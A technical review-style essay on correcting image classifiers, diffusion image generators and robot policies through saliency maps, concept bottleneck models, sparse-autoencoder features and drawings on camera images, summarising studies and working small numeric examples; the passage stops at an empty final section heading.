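Erasing the agar from the map doesn't guarantee that the network ignores it. Earlier layers combine information from neighbouring pixels, so a feature at the edge of the leaf may already contain information about the agar next to it.

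### Is it worth the engineers' time?

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*, interviewed five engineers who used saliency maps in their work. The engineers valued the maps for finding faults but struggled to act on what they found. One said that picking out examples of good or bad maps felt like "cherry picking", because nobody could tell whether the examples represented a pattern or noise. Another would not use a new tool if it took more effort than his current checks. A third thought correcting maps by hand was a good idea in principle, but pointed out that annotators would need training and that engineers wouldn't want to bear the cost. He said that in his industry "accuracy is still the king".

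The researchers then built DeepFuse to reduce that effort. It groups images by the objects that the model's maps highlight, such as people or bicycles, and the user says which objects are relevant. When a map highlights something irrelevant, DeepFuse suggests a new boundary, which the user can accept or redraw. The model then trains to reduce both its errors and the difference between its maps and the corrected ones.

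Twelve people with experience of such networks used DeepFuse to correct a model that classified people in photographs as men or women. The researchers had put a green star in the corner of a third of the training photographs of men. The stars appeared only on photographs of women in the validation images, which participants corrected, and in the test images. Participants spent an average of 25 minutes on the corrections and came back the next day, because retraining took at least a few hours.

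| Model | Accuracy | Overlap of map and person (IoU) | Reasonable maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 0.12 | 51.8% |
| Retrained without map corrections | 79.0% | 0.26 | 79.4% |
| Retrained with map corrections | 82.95% | 0.39 | 89.55% |

Corrected maps added only about four points of accuracy, and most of the improvement came without them. Sun and colleagues report a highly significant difference between the last two rows, but they seem to have compared the 12 participants' models with a single model counted 12 times.

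The test also doesn't show that the models ignored the star. In both the test images and the images that participants corrected, a star always indicated a woman. If the retraining used the corrected images, a model could have improved by learning the opposite false rule, that a star means a woman. A test with no stars, or with stars placed at random, would have ruled this out.

People spent 25 minutes on 500 images, or about three seconds per image. At that rate, a million images would take over 800 hours, and five of the 12 participants raised concerns about larger datasets. But users may not need to correct every image, as Ross and colleagues' result with 50 examples suggests. Six participants also said that people may disagree about where a model's attention should be.

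### Accuracy without the false clue

More recent experiments have tested corrected models on data where the false clue no longer helps. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) planted false clues in a dataset and compared two ways of using marks that showed the relevant part of each image. Methods that constrain the map, as the gradient penalty does, increased the share of the map's weight on the relevant part by up to 14 percentage points on average but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Methods that use the marks to create altered training images, as CAIPI does, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and also made the models rely more on the relevant part.

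*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) provides similar evidence. On three datasets with strong false clues, its method of training on people's reasons gave higher accuracy on clean test images than a gradient penalty did, whatever the size of the training set. The marks contain useful information, but penalizing gradients may not be the best way to use it.

Dembinsky and colleagues got the clearest gains from altered images when they could separate the false clue from the relevant part of the image. That is easy when the clue is agar next to a leaf. But if a model relies on the colour of the leaf when it should use the shape of the spots, a user who marks the leaf's pixels as irrelevant also removes the useful information, because both are in the same pixels. Correcting such a model requires an interface that lets the user change a concept, such as colour, instead of a region.

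### When the map improves but the behaviour doesn't

A much better map may bring so little extra accuracy because it doesn't show everything the model uses, so a user can correct the map without changing the model's behaviour.

The two-pixel model can do this. Suppose the agar's contribution to the score changes from 3x₂ to a function that equals +3 when x₂ is above 0.5 and −3 when x₂ is below −0.5, with a steep slope in between. In the training images, x₂ is always +1 or −1, where the function is flat and its gradient is zero. The agar is therefore dark on the saliency map, and the penalty is zero. But changing the agar from +1 to −1 still lowers the probability of infection from 0.982 to 0.119, as it did before the correction.

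In this example, the gradient correctly shows that a tiny change to the agar would have no effect, but the user is asking about a large change. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be close to zero when a model is far from changing its answer.

Integrated gradients would catch the problem here. This method starts from a reference image, often a blank one, changes it gradually into the real image and averages the gradients along the way. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give the formula

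contribution of pixel i = (xᵢ − uᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path

where u is the reference image. If the agar pixel goes from 0 to +1, the path crosses the slope and the contribution is 3. With a reference value of 0.8, however, the path would miss the slope and the contribution would be zero.

Developers can also change the penalty. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, argue that ordinary saliency is a poor training signal because it is unreliable. Their loss also requires the explanation to be robust. It reduced errors on test images by 20% compared with the best earlier methods, from, say, ten in a hundred images to eight.

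The best-known evidence against saliency maps comes from the sanity checks that Julius Adebayo and others published in 2018. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, which destroys what it has learned, and checked whether the maps changed. With some methods, such as guided backpropagation, the maps hardly changed and still traced the outlines of objects. A user who corrected such a map would mostly be editing those outlines rather than an explanation of the model's answer. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, so the result doesn't discredit every map. But the test is easy to pass, and even a misleading map like the two-pixel model's could pass it.

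*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reaches its decision. A common way to measure it is to black out the 10% of image pixels that the saliency map marks brightest, then 20% and so on up to 90%, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. If confidence hardly falls, the map has probably highlighted the wrong pixels.

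They also describe how even a faithful map can mislead a user who has a different question in mind. Fur texture may explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu" but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". A user who assumes the map explains the second choice might mark the fur as irrelevant and remove something the model needs for the first.

Users also cannot judge faithfulness by how convincing a map looks. Bhusal and colleagues changed how they trained networks so that the maps would be cleaner and more stable, and 65 people rated the new maps as more trustworthy. The new maps did no worse on a test of faithfulness, but the network's accuracy on one set of photographs fell from 96.3% to 66.6%.

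### Testing on altered images

A more direct check is to change only the suspected clue in the image and see whether the answer changes. Schramowski and colleagues did this when they replaced the agar. The check doesn't depend on the saliency map, so it would expose the two-pixel model even though the map looks clean.

Researchers can use the same idea to test methods for making explanation maps. *GridVQA-X* (2026) trains one model to answer questions about images from the positions of objects and another to exploit planted false clues. Because the researchers know what each model relies on, they can check whether a method's maps show the difference.

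This check works only for clues that someone already suspects. A model that stops using the agar might start using the lighting, and a test that changes only the agar would miss this. Saliency maps can suggest which clues to alter, even if they can't prove that the model has stopped using a clue.

Ross and colleagues also offer a way to find clues that a model may be wrongly relying on without anyone marking the images. They train a model, then train a second one with a penalty for relying on the pixels where the first model's gradients were largest, and repeat. This produces several models that may rely on different clues, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits with grey squares, the second model recovered the accuracy lost to the squares, although some later models began to use the squares again.

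### What people read into an explanation

A bright patch of agar on a gradient map means that a small change there would change the score. The map doesn't show whether the score would go up or down, or what the model would do with another leaf, so people often guess.

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Four of them saw that a factor had lowered an applicant's score and took this to show how the score would respond if the factor changed, which the chart didn't show. Showing three kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably correct such mistakes, because people often stuck with the one they found most intuitive.

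In a larger study, 316 people each saw one of two types of explanation, either a chart of how much each factor contributed or curves showing how the score would change with each factor. They then answered ten questions. For six of them, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants had first practised with a chat tool that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer their question. The full version, Explanation Navigator, also showed them another explanation that could. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that people recognized:

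| Help during practice | Contribution chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat tool explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants could not use the chat tool while answering the questions, so they must have learned something about the explanations. People who used Explanation Navigator also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. They spent about six minutes longer on the study than people with no help, which may account for part of the gain, but the two chat groups took almost the same time. The study used credit data, so the percentages may differ for saliency maps.

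Partly correct explanations may not help people much either. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), people tried to predict an AI's decisions from explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. While they practised with feedback, only the group with fully correct explanations did better than chance on average. A user who has corrected most of a map may therefore still be unable to predict the model's decisions.

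People can correct a model's explanations reasonably well. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) had 713 people correct boxes that supposedly showed where a model had found a face. The corrections were generally satisfactory, and the order in which people saw right and wrong boxes had only small effects. Explanations of a diagnosis may be harder to correct, because the right reason, unlike the position of a face, may be unclear even to an expert.

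A repaired map can also make people trust a model more than they should. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students three sessions with identical predictions from a simulated learner. Without explanations, 35% believed that it had learned the correct rule. This rose to 65% when the explanations came to match the rule and fell to 12% when they did not. Seventeen students are too few for precise estimates, but the explanations clearly changed their opinion of the learner. An interface could reduce this risk by showing, next to the corrected map, the model's answers on copies of the image with the marked region replaced.

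## Changing the concepts inside the model

If a plant model stored the colour of a leaf and the shape of its spots as separate values, a user could correct one without changing the other. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained image classifiers with this kind of structure.

A concept bottleneck model first predicts the values of a set of named concepts from an image, such as "bone spur" for a knee X-ray. It then predicts the answer from those values alone. If a value is wrong, the user can overwrite it, and the model recalculates the answer.

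Suppose a is the predicted probability of a bone spur and b that of a narrowed joint space, and the model calculates

score = 2a + 1.5b − 2

p(severe arthritis) = 1 / (1 + e^−score)

| | a | b | Score | p(severe arthritis) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own prediction | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| Radiologist sets a to 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| Radiologist also sets b to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

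The model had missed a bone spur, and adding it nearly doubles the probability of severe arthritis. Confirming the narrowed joint raises the probability a little further. The radiologist could also set *a* to 0 to see how much the answer depends on the spur.

These edits correct only one result, so the model may miss a similar spur in the next X-ray. The concepts usually appear as boxes or sliders beside the image, so the radiologist can tell the model that there is a spur but not where it is.

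### Corrections by a program

Koh and colleagues tried two tasks. In one, the model graded arthritis in X-rays from 0 to 3 using ten concepts. In the other, it identified 200 bird species using 112 concepts, such as wing colour. Predicting the concepts first reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. On X-rays, the typical error (the root mean square) was 0.42 to 0.44 grades for the bottleneck models and 0.44 for an ordinary network. On birds, the best bottleneck model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs and the ordinary network on 17.5%.

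Replacing two concepts with their true values reduced the X-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A program supplied those values, so the result assumes a user who always agrees with the reference labels. The bird experiment also assumed that all birds of a species have the same concepts, and Koh and colleagues call its results optimistic.

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a written caption as the bottleneck, so a user can correct the model by typing in a missing concept. Adding one concept raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on images from the 20 classes the model most often got wrong. However, the software chose the concept from the correct class, which partly revealed the answer.

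Concepts can also make a model less dependent on false clues. Koh and colleagues pasted birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species had one type of background in training and another in the test. The ordinary network was wrong on 62.7% of the test images, and the bottleneck models on 48 to 50%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

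The main drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in thousands of training images, and users can then correct only the concepts that were labelled. One recent bird classifier needed 28,470 labels to learn six concepts, but only 51 photographs to learn to tell two species apart using those concepts.

### Corrections by people

That classifier comes from Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, who tested whether concepts help people make better decisions. In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent. In the other, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, of which the model got eight right, and received one of four kinds of help:

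| Help from the model | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

Letting people edit the concepts added at most a point to the benefit of seeing them. Seeing the concepts helped people catch some of the model's mistakes. On emails the model got wrong, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer.

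In the bird study, people mostly edited the right concepts, changing 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. But 35% of those who could edit never did. Without them, the group's accuracy rises to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This comparison is weak because people who choose to edit may also be more careful, and the researchers could not remove the less careful people from the other group in the same way. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but point out that excluding the people who never edited made no difference in the email study.

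Experts did not clearly benefit either. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, had 12 people with dermatology expertise diagnose skin lesions. Seven of them made 93 edits in total. The edits generally maintained or improved the accuracy of the concepts, but the model's diagnoses mostly got no better and sometimes got worse. The experts who made edits were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

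Some of the edits that made the model's answer worse were probably experiments. Furby and colleagues classify 45 of the 93 as exploratory, for example because the expert moved a slider only partway or changed the same concept more than once. A fairer measure would use only the values the expert believed to be true.

In a second study, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a model. With a deliberately weakened model, players who edited concepts chose the right move 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for players who could have edited but didn't. With an accurate model, the figures were 83.8% and 86.6%. Editing would plausibly help more when there are more errors to fix, but each group had only 13 people before this split, and the overall effect of editing was not significant.

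### Information hidden in a concept

Correcting a concept value can also make the answer worse because the value encodes information beyond the concept itself, a problem researchers call leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti et al., 2025) demonstrates this with a task in which the right answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is present.

Suppose the first concept is absent from two images and the second is present in only one, so the answer should be "yes" for that image and "no" for the other. The model gives the first concept a value of 0.4 in the "yes" image and 0.1 in the "no" image. Both values are below 0.5, so the interface correctly displays "absent" for both images. But the last part of the model has learned to answer "yes" whenever the first concept's value is above 0.25. If a user confirms that the first concept is absent from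 the "yes" image, the software replaces 0.4 with 0 and the model wrongly answers "no".

A model can have perfect accuracy and still give wrong answers when its concepts are set to their true values. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on synthetic images, both with perfect accuracy on the concepts and the answers. When they set every concept to its true value, one model lost nothing, while the other scored 67 points below what was possible from the true concepts. The worse model had been trained with a much smaller penalty for concept errors. Koh and colleagues found a milder effect in 2020, when true concept values slightly increased the error of an X-ray model trained with a small penalty.

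Leakage could hide the real reason for a medical recommendation. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so the model may learn to store clues about the spread in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then erase those clues without knowing it.

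*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) attributes the problem to training, which requires each value to predict its concept but doesn't stop it from containing other information. The paper adds a penalty that pulls the value towards one fixed number when the concept is present and another when it is absent. In the example above, this would push 0.4 and 0.1 towards the same number. A simpler solution is to round every value to 0 or 1 before the model uses it.

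A model can also base its concept values on the wrong part of the image. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, reported that predicted concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. That evidence came from explanations such as saliency maps, which can misrepresent what the model uses, but it is still a reason to test the concepts on altered images.

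### Should developers remove all leakage?

A model without leakage can be much less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. A classifier that used only these concepts was right 47.6% of the time. Adding 500 unnamed values, which could store anything useful about the image, raised accuracy to 73.3%.

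The unnamed values can make corrections useless, because the model may learn to rely on them and ignore the named concepts. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a term to the training loss:

L_int = error in the answer after every named concept has its true value

This rewards the model for using the true concepts when it receives them. With a large enough weight on this term, correcting concepts raised accuracy again. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts the model weighted most for each species also matched those of a model without leakage, about as many as matched between two training runs of that model.

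So leakage doesn't always prevent corrections from working, but the doctor in the cancer example still can't see or correct what the unnamed values contain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model can fully explain its answer with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a leaky model is at least more accurate. This is a good argument for identifying birds, but it is less convincing when a doctor is responsible for checking the reason for a treatment. The corrections in these experiments also came from a program.

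Unnamed values, which give a model extra information about the image, are riskier when the image is unfamiliar. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added slight random noise to photographs and then corrected every concept. Models with unnamed values were still less accurate than on clean photographs, because the noise had also affected those values and correcting the concepts did not fix them. A basic bottleneck model, without these values, was equally accurate on noisy and clean images once all of its concepts were correct.

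Their solution is to use less of the extra information when the model is unsure about a concept:

concept representation = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) × part that depends on the image

Here p is the predicted probability of the concept and H is the entropy in bits. At p = 0.5, the entropy is 1 and the model ignores the part that depends on the image. At p = 0.9, the model uses about 53% of that part. This method relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar images. If the model is confidently wrong, the extra information still gets through.

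### Finding concepts without labels

Most image generators have no list of concepts to edit. Their activations, which are the numbers a network calculates between its input and output, mix many concepts together. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, use this version:

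z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b)))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

The input x is the list of activations for one patch of the picture. The first line calculates how strongly each feature is present, sets negative values to zero and keeps only the k largest. The second line approximates x by adding up the remaining features. Training adjusts W_enc, W_dec and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible.

Suppose a patch has two activations, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If b is zero and W_enc uses the same directions, the features' strengths are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, only the strongest feature, the third, remains, and 5 × (0.6, 0.8) gives (3, 4) again. One feature now describes the patch instead of two activations. Real autoencoders do this on a larger scale, and the one used by Tinaz and colleagues has 5,120 features for 1,280 activations.

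This training needs no concept labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what the features mean. Tinaz and colleagues generated pictures and ran object detectors on them. They named a feature after an object if the area where the feature was active overlapped the object's mask with an IoU above 0.5. A feature may therefore have several names, or a name that covers only part of what it does.

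The features also accounted for only about 50 to 63% of the variation in the activations of the layer that the researchers edited. Replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction would have lost the rest, so the researchers added features to the original activations or subtracted features from them. The uncaptured variation can still influence the picture, but the user has no way to adjust it.

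### Paint With Ember

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, turned such features into brushes. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (2025) describes its tool, Paint With Ember, which works as follows:

1. SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, divides the picture into 16 by 16 patches. The tool reads the activations for these 256 patches from a layer that determines the overall composition.
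2. A sparse autoencoder expresses each patch as a combination of a few of its 10,240 features.
3. The software groups features that occur together into concepts. It might divide a picture of a horse into "background trees", "galloping horse" and "grassy field".
4. The user changes where these concepts appear on a canvas.
5. The software puts the edited values back into SDXL-Turbo, which generates a new picture in one to four steps.

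The third step is needed because a picture can have hundreds of active features, which are too many to paint with. The software approximates the table of features, A, as the product of two smaller tables without negative numbers:

A ≈ S × B

For N concepts, S has 256 rows and N columns and records how strong each concept is in each patch. B has N rows and 10,240 columns and records which features make up each concept. Goodfire found that three to eight concepts usually divided a picture most intuitively.

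| What the user does | What changes |
|---|---|
| Paints a concept | Its strength in the painted patches of S |
| Drags it | Its strengths move to other patches in S |
| Erases it | Its strength in those patches becomes zero |
| Makes it stronger everywhere | Its whole column in S increases |
| Changes what it looks like | The feature weights in its row of B |

Suppose the concept "dog" has a weight of 3 for fur and 1 for ears, and its strength in a patch is 2. It then adds 6 to the patch's fur value and 2 to its ear value. Erasing the dog from the patch removes both amounts, and dragging it two patches to the right moves them there. If the user lowers the fur weight to 1, the dog adds 2 to the patch's fur value instead of 6, and the amount it adds falls by the same proportion in every other patch where it appears.

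The canvas is a shared visual space, unlike the boxes beside an X-ray, but it is coarse. In a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, each patch covers 32 by 32 pixels, so a user can place a dog but not fix the edge of its ear. The rest of the picture may also change, because the edit alters the model's activations rather than the pixels, and later layers combine information from different patches. Software that edits within a mask can prevent this by copying back the pixels outside the mask.

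Goodfire found that written prompts and painted concepts could interact in unintuitive ways, especially when they conflicted, for example if the prompt asked for a cat where the user had painted a dog. After user testing, the company limited prompts to describing the style.

Labeling was also a problem for features that represent a position, such as the top border or the four corners of the picture. Goodfire had a language model name each feature from three pictures generated with it. Those pictures have to contain something, so the label may name an object that has nothing to do with what the feature does. These features also produced concepts that ran in stripes along the border, and the software had to leave them out when it formed the groups.

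One feature was often not enough. Painting with a "cat head" concept made of many features produced a cat's head, but painting with only the concept's strongest feature produced a strange creature. This is a good reason to group features, but users may not be able to predict what a single feature will draw from its name.

Paint With Ember is a demonstration. User testing helped with its design, but Goodfire reports no controlled study of whether it helps people get the picture they want faster or more often. Because the company released the sparse autoencoder as well as the app, researchers could run such a study with their own interface.

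### When layout and style become fixed

SDXL-Turbo generates a picture in a few steps, but other diffusion models take dozens, and an edit may work at one step and fail at another. Tinaz and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older model, run for 50 steps. In one test, they tried to move an object, such as an apple, into a chosen quarter of the picture by adding its features to the activations there and subtracting them everywhere else. In another, they added a style feature, such as "cartoon", to the whole picture.

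| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Closer to the chosen style | Difference from the original after a style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.114 |

The object would land in the correct quarter 25% of the time by chance, so layout edits worked well only in the early stage. At the first step, when the picture still looked like noise, features could already predict roughly where objects would end up, with an average IoU of about 0.26.

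Style edits worked best in the middle stage. The 78% success rate for the final stage is misleading because any increase in similarity to the style counted as a success. The average increase in the final stage was less than a third of that in the middle stage, and the visible changes were mostly in texture. Early style edits often rearranged the picture without giving it the intended style.

In the layout test, the researchers set the edit strength to 4,000 in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, so the comparison between stages was not perfectly even. But the middle-stage edits distorted pictures without moving the objects, so a lack of strength is probably not the main reason they failed. The early edits may have needed so much strength because this model has connections that carry information around the edited layer.

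These results pose a problem for correction, because a user sees that the apple is in the wrong place only when the picture is finished, and by then moving its features no longer works. The software has to start again with the new layout, which may change other parts of the picture. SDXL-Turbo makes starting again quick, but its few steps don't correspond neatly to the three stages in the older model.

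The demo for *One-Step is Enough*, which uses a slower version of SDXL, lets users choose the steps at which a painted feature applies and has separate brushes for composition and style. According to the instructions, some brushes don't mix well with some images, so users have to experiment.

### What access to the internals adds

For a classifier, the main benefit is that users can correct the model by editing the same concepts that explain its answer. In a concept bottleneck model without leakage, the answer depends only on the concepts on the screen, so changing one shows exactly how much it matters. A saliency map doesn't guarantee this. However, the sparrow study suggests that people may get most of the benefit from seeing the concepts, even if they can't edit them.

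The benefit is harder to identify for an image generator. Goodfire's features can adapt to what is already in the picture. For example, painting "hands on face in distress" onto a monkey makes it raise its paws to its face. But a user could mask the monkey and ask for the same thing in words, or draw an arrow from its paws to its face.

In a fair test, everyone would use the same generator and make the same requests, such as moving a dog to the left without changing the garden. Researchers would randomly assign participants to either paint with the model's internal concepts or mark the picture and write an instruction. They would record time, attempts and unwanted changes, and judges would rate the results without knowing which tool had produced each picture.

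A third group should get the same canvas and brushes as the first, but with software that converts the painted areas into ordinary instructions. If this group did as well as the first, the benefit would come from the canvas rather than from access to the model's internals. The researchers could also ask people to predict each result before seeing it, since named brushes address Agrawala's complaint about image generators only if people's predictions improve.

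## Correcting robots and vehicles on the camera image

A robot's policy (the model that chooses its next actions from what it observes) outputs movements, and some of their effects can't be undone. A user can regenerate an image that has an apple in the wrong corner, but can't reverse a spill after a robot tips a teapot too early. The user therefore has to correct a movement before it starts or while there is still time to change it.

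A person or the software therefore has to notice the problem early. In some systems, a person watches the robot and decides when to step in. In others, the software requests help, as ThriftyDAgger does when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, points out that such requests must come early enough to prevent the failure but not so often that they waste people's effort.

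The machine also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A robot arm can usually stop above the table, but a truck can't safely stop in the fast lane. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that if nobody answered a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

The other difficulty is that a camera image is flat. In a simple camera model, an object X metres to the side of the camera's axis and Z metres away appears

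u = f × X / Z

pixels from the centre of the image, where f depends on the lens. With f = 600, a cup 0.1 m to the side and 0.5 m away appears at u = 120, and so does a cup 0.2 m to the side and 1 m away. A depth camera can tell the two apart if the user clicks on the cup itself, but not if the user clicks on a point in mid-air where the gripper should go.

A point on the image leaves out the gripper's orientation and how far it is open, as well as its depth. The point supplies two numbers, but even a simple gripper needs seven at each moment: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it is open.

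| Mark | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Where the gripper should end up in the image | Depth, route, speed, grip |
| Drawn trace | The route across the image | Depth, speed, grip |
| Rotation arrow | The axis and direction of a turn | Angle, speed |
| Written direction, such as "left and down" | Rough movement in three dimensions | Exact route, speed, grip |

### Redrawing the plan before the robot moves

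One way to gain time is to have the robot show its plan first. Tan, Co and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sketcher*, built a system that works in four steps:

1. The model looks at the camera images and works out the next sub-task, such as moving a teapot to a cup.
2. It writes the coordinates of boxes, points and arrows that describe the movement.
3. The software draws these marks on the image from the robot's own camera.
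4. The policy takes the marked image as input and generates the movement.

For a tea-pouring task, the model might put a point on the handle to show where to grip and draw an arrow from the spout to the cup. A rotation arrow near the handle then shows which way to tilt. Before the last step, a person can pause the robot and move a box or redraw an arrow. The person can also change a plan that would have worked, for example to give the robot a safer route.

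Each drawing covers only one sub-task, so the person can correct the plan at every sub-task. In simulation, using one drawing per sub-task gave an average success rate of 31.7%, compared with 20.2% when one drawing covered the whole task.

Wrong drawings caused 61% of the system's failures, so Tan and colleagues tested how much human edits would help. The table shows the percentage of sub-tasks that real robots completed:

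| Task | No edits | With edits | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy a table | 52.0% | 75.0% | 48% |
| Pour tea | 27.6% | 44.0% | 23% |
| Pick up and place an object | 67.0% | 85.5% | 56% |

Even with edits, the robot failed to complete more than half of the tea-pouring sub-tasks, so these figures don't support Tan and colleagues' claim that the edits brought success on their hardest tasks to "near-perfection". Pouring may have improved least because it depends on how far and how fast the pot tilts, and the arrows specify neither. The samples were also small, with ten runs per model for tidying, ten for pouring and 30 for picking up objects.

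Small inaccuracies in a person's edit should matter less. During training, the researchers randomly shifted the boxes while keeping an IoU of at least 0.8 with the correct box, so the policy learned to tolerate some error. The typical hand-drawn box in the study by Moskalenko and colleagues would have an IoU of about 0.78, just below that minimum, but adjusting a box on the screen should be easier than drawing one from memory.

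Checking a drawing takes three to five seconds. Tidying the table has 16 sub-tasks, so the checks would take a person 48 to 80 seconds, and the model needs several seconds to plan and draw each sub-task. These delays are reasonable for a robot that can wait, as long as the person checks each drawing rather than approving it out of automation bias.

### From a drawn trace to a movement

With Action-Sketcher, developers have to train the policy to follow drawings. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is designed to let people steer existing policies without retraining them. It works with policies that generate movements by diffusion or a related method called flow matching. Such a policy turns noise into a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. The robot carries out the chunk, and the policy generates the next one.

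When the robot is about to go wrong, RoboPrompt works as follows:

1. The user draws a trace or a point on the camera image, gives a rough direction, or does both.
2. A small model converts this into an action draft, a complete chunk of gripper movements.
3. The software adds noise to the draft.
4. The robot's own policy removes the noise, which adjusts the draft to suit the task.
5. The robot carries out the result. For later chunks, the software adds more noise, so the drawing gradually loses influence.

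The small model has to supply the depth and timing that the drawing leaves out. It learned to do this from 500 recordings of the robot moving around. The software projected the gripper's later positions onto the camera image and joined them into the trace a person would have drawn to ask for that movement, so nobody had to draw on the recordings. The researchers also shifted and scaled the traces at random, since people draw imprecisely.

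The third step uses the formula

z = (1 − γ) × draft + γ × noise

and the policy then removes the noise from z. The value γ (gamma) controls how much the drawing counts. At γ = 0, z is the draft itself and there is no noise to remove, so the robot does exactly what the draft specifies. At γ = 1, nothing remains of the draft, and the robot does what it would have done without the user.

Suppose one number in the draft is 10, which means a large movement to the left, and the random noise is −2. With γ = 0.2, z is 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, so the policy starts close to the user's request. With γ = 0.8, z is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4, so the policy generates the movement almost from scratch. If γ starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.3 with each chunk, the drawing directly influences the first three chunks but not the fourth.

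In practice, γ does not work as an even dial. Zou and colleagues found that even a few steps of noise removal could change the draft a lot, which would make control jump suddenly from the user to the policy. They therefore replaced the random noise with a mixture:

noise = √(1 − ρ²) × reversed noise + ρ × random noise

The reversed noise comes from running the policy's noise removal backwards from the draft. *SteerAct* (2026) describes this method, flow reversal steering, as mapping candidate actions back to the noise that produces them. If the policy removes this noise again, it largely returns to the draft. The random part lets the policy move away from the draft, and ρ sets its share. With ρ = 0.6, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6. Their squares add up to 1, so the overall amount of noise stays about the same. With the mixture, control shifted from the draft to the policy at an almost steady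 rate as γ increased.

### Choosing among the policy's own actions

Inference-Time Policy Steering, a 2025 method by Yanwei Wang and others, also lets people steer a robot without retraining it. The user's visual guidance biases which actions a diffusion policy generates. Zou and colleagues explain that this only reweights actions the policy already favours. If the policy has never learned to back a jammed slice of bread out of a toaster, it may have no suitable action to choose.

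The simplest method of this kind generates several candidate actions and keeps the one closest to the drawing. If each candidate has a probability p of being suitable, the chance that at least one of N candidates is suitable is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With five independent candidates, the chance that at least one is workable is 83% if each has a 30% chance of being workable, but only 5% if each has a 1% chance. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) states the underlying assumption that the policy can generate workable actions and only has trouble selecting them.

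In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), a vision-language model draws a trace on the image once at the start, and software then compares five candidates with it while keeping the robot's control rate at 15 steps per second. The comparison takes less than a millisecond. A person couldn't judge the candidates in the 67 milliseconds available per step, but could draw the trace at the start and leave the comparisons to the software.

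Because RoboPrompt starts from the user's draft, it can produce movements that the policy would rarely generate. This also makes a bad drawing more dangerous. When γ is close to 0, the policy can do little to correct a trace that runs into the side of the toaster. A method that only chooses among the policy's own actions would be less likely to follow that trace.

### How well drawing steers a robot

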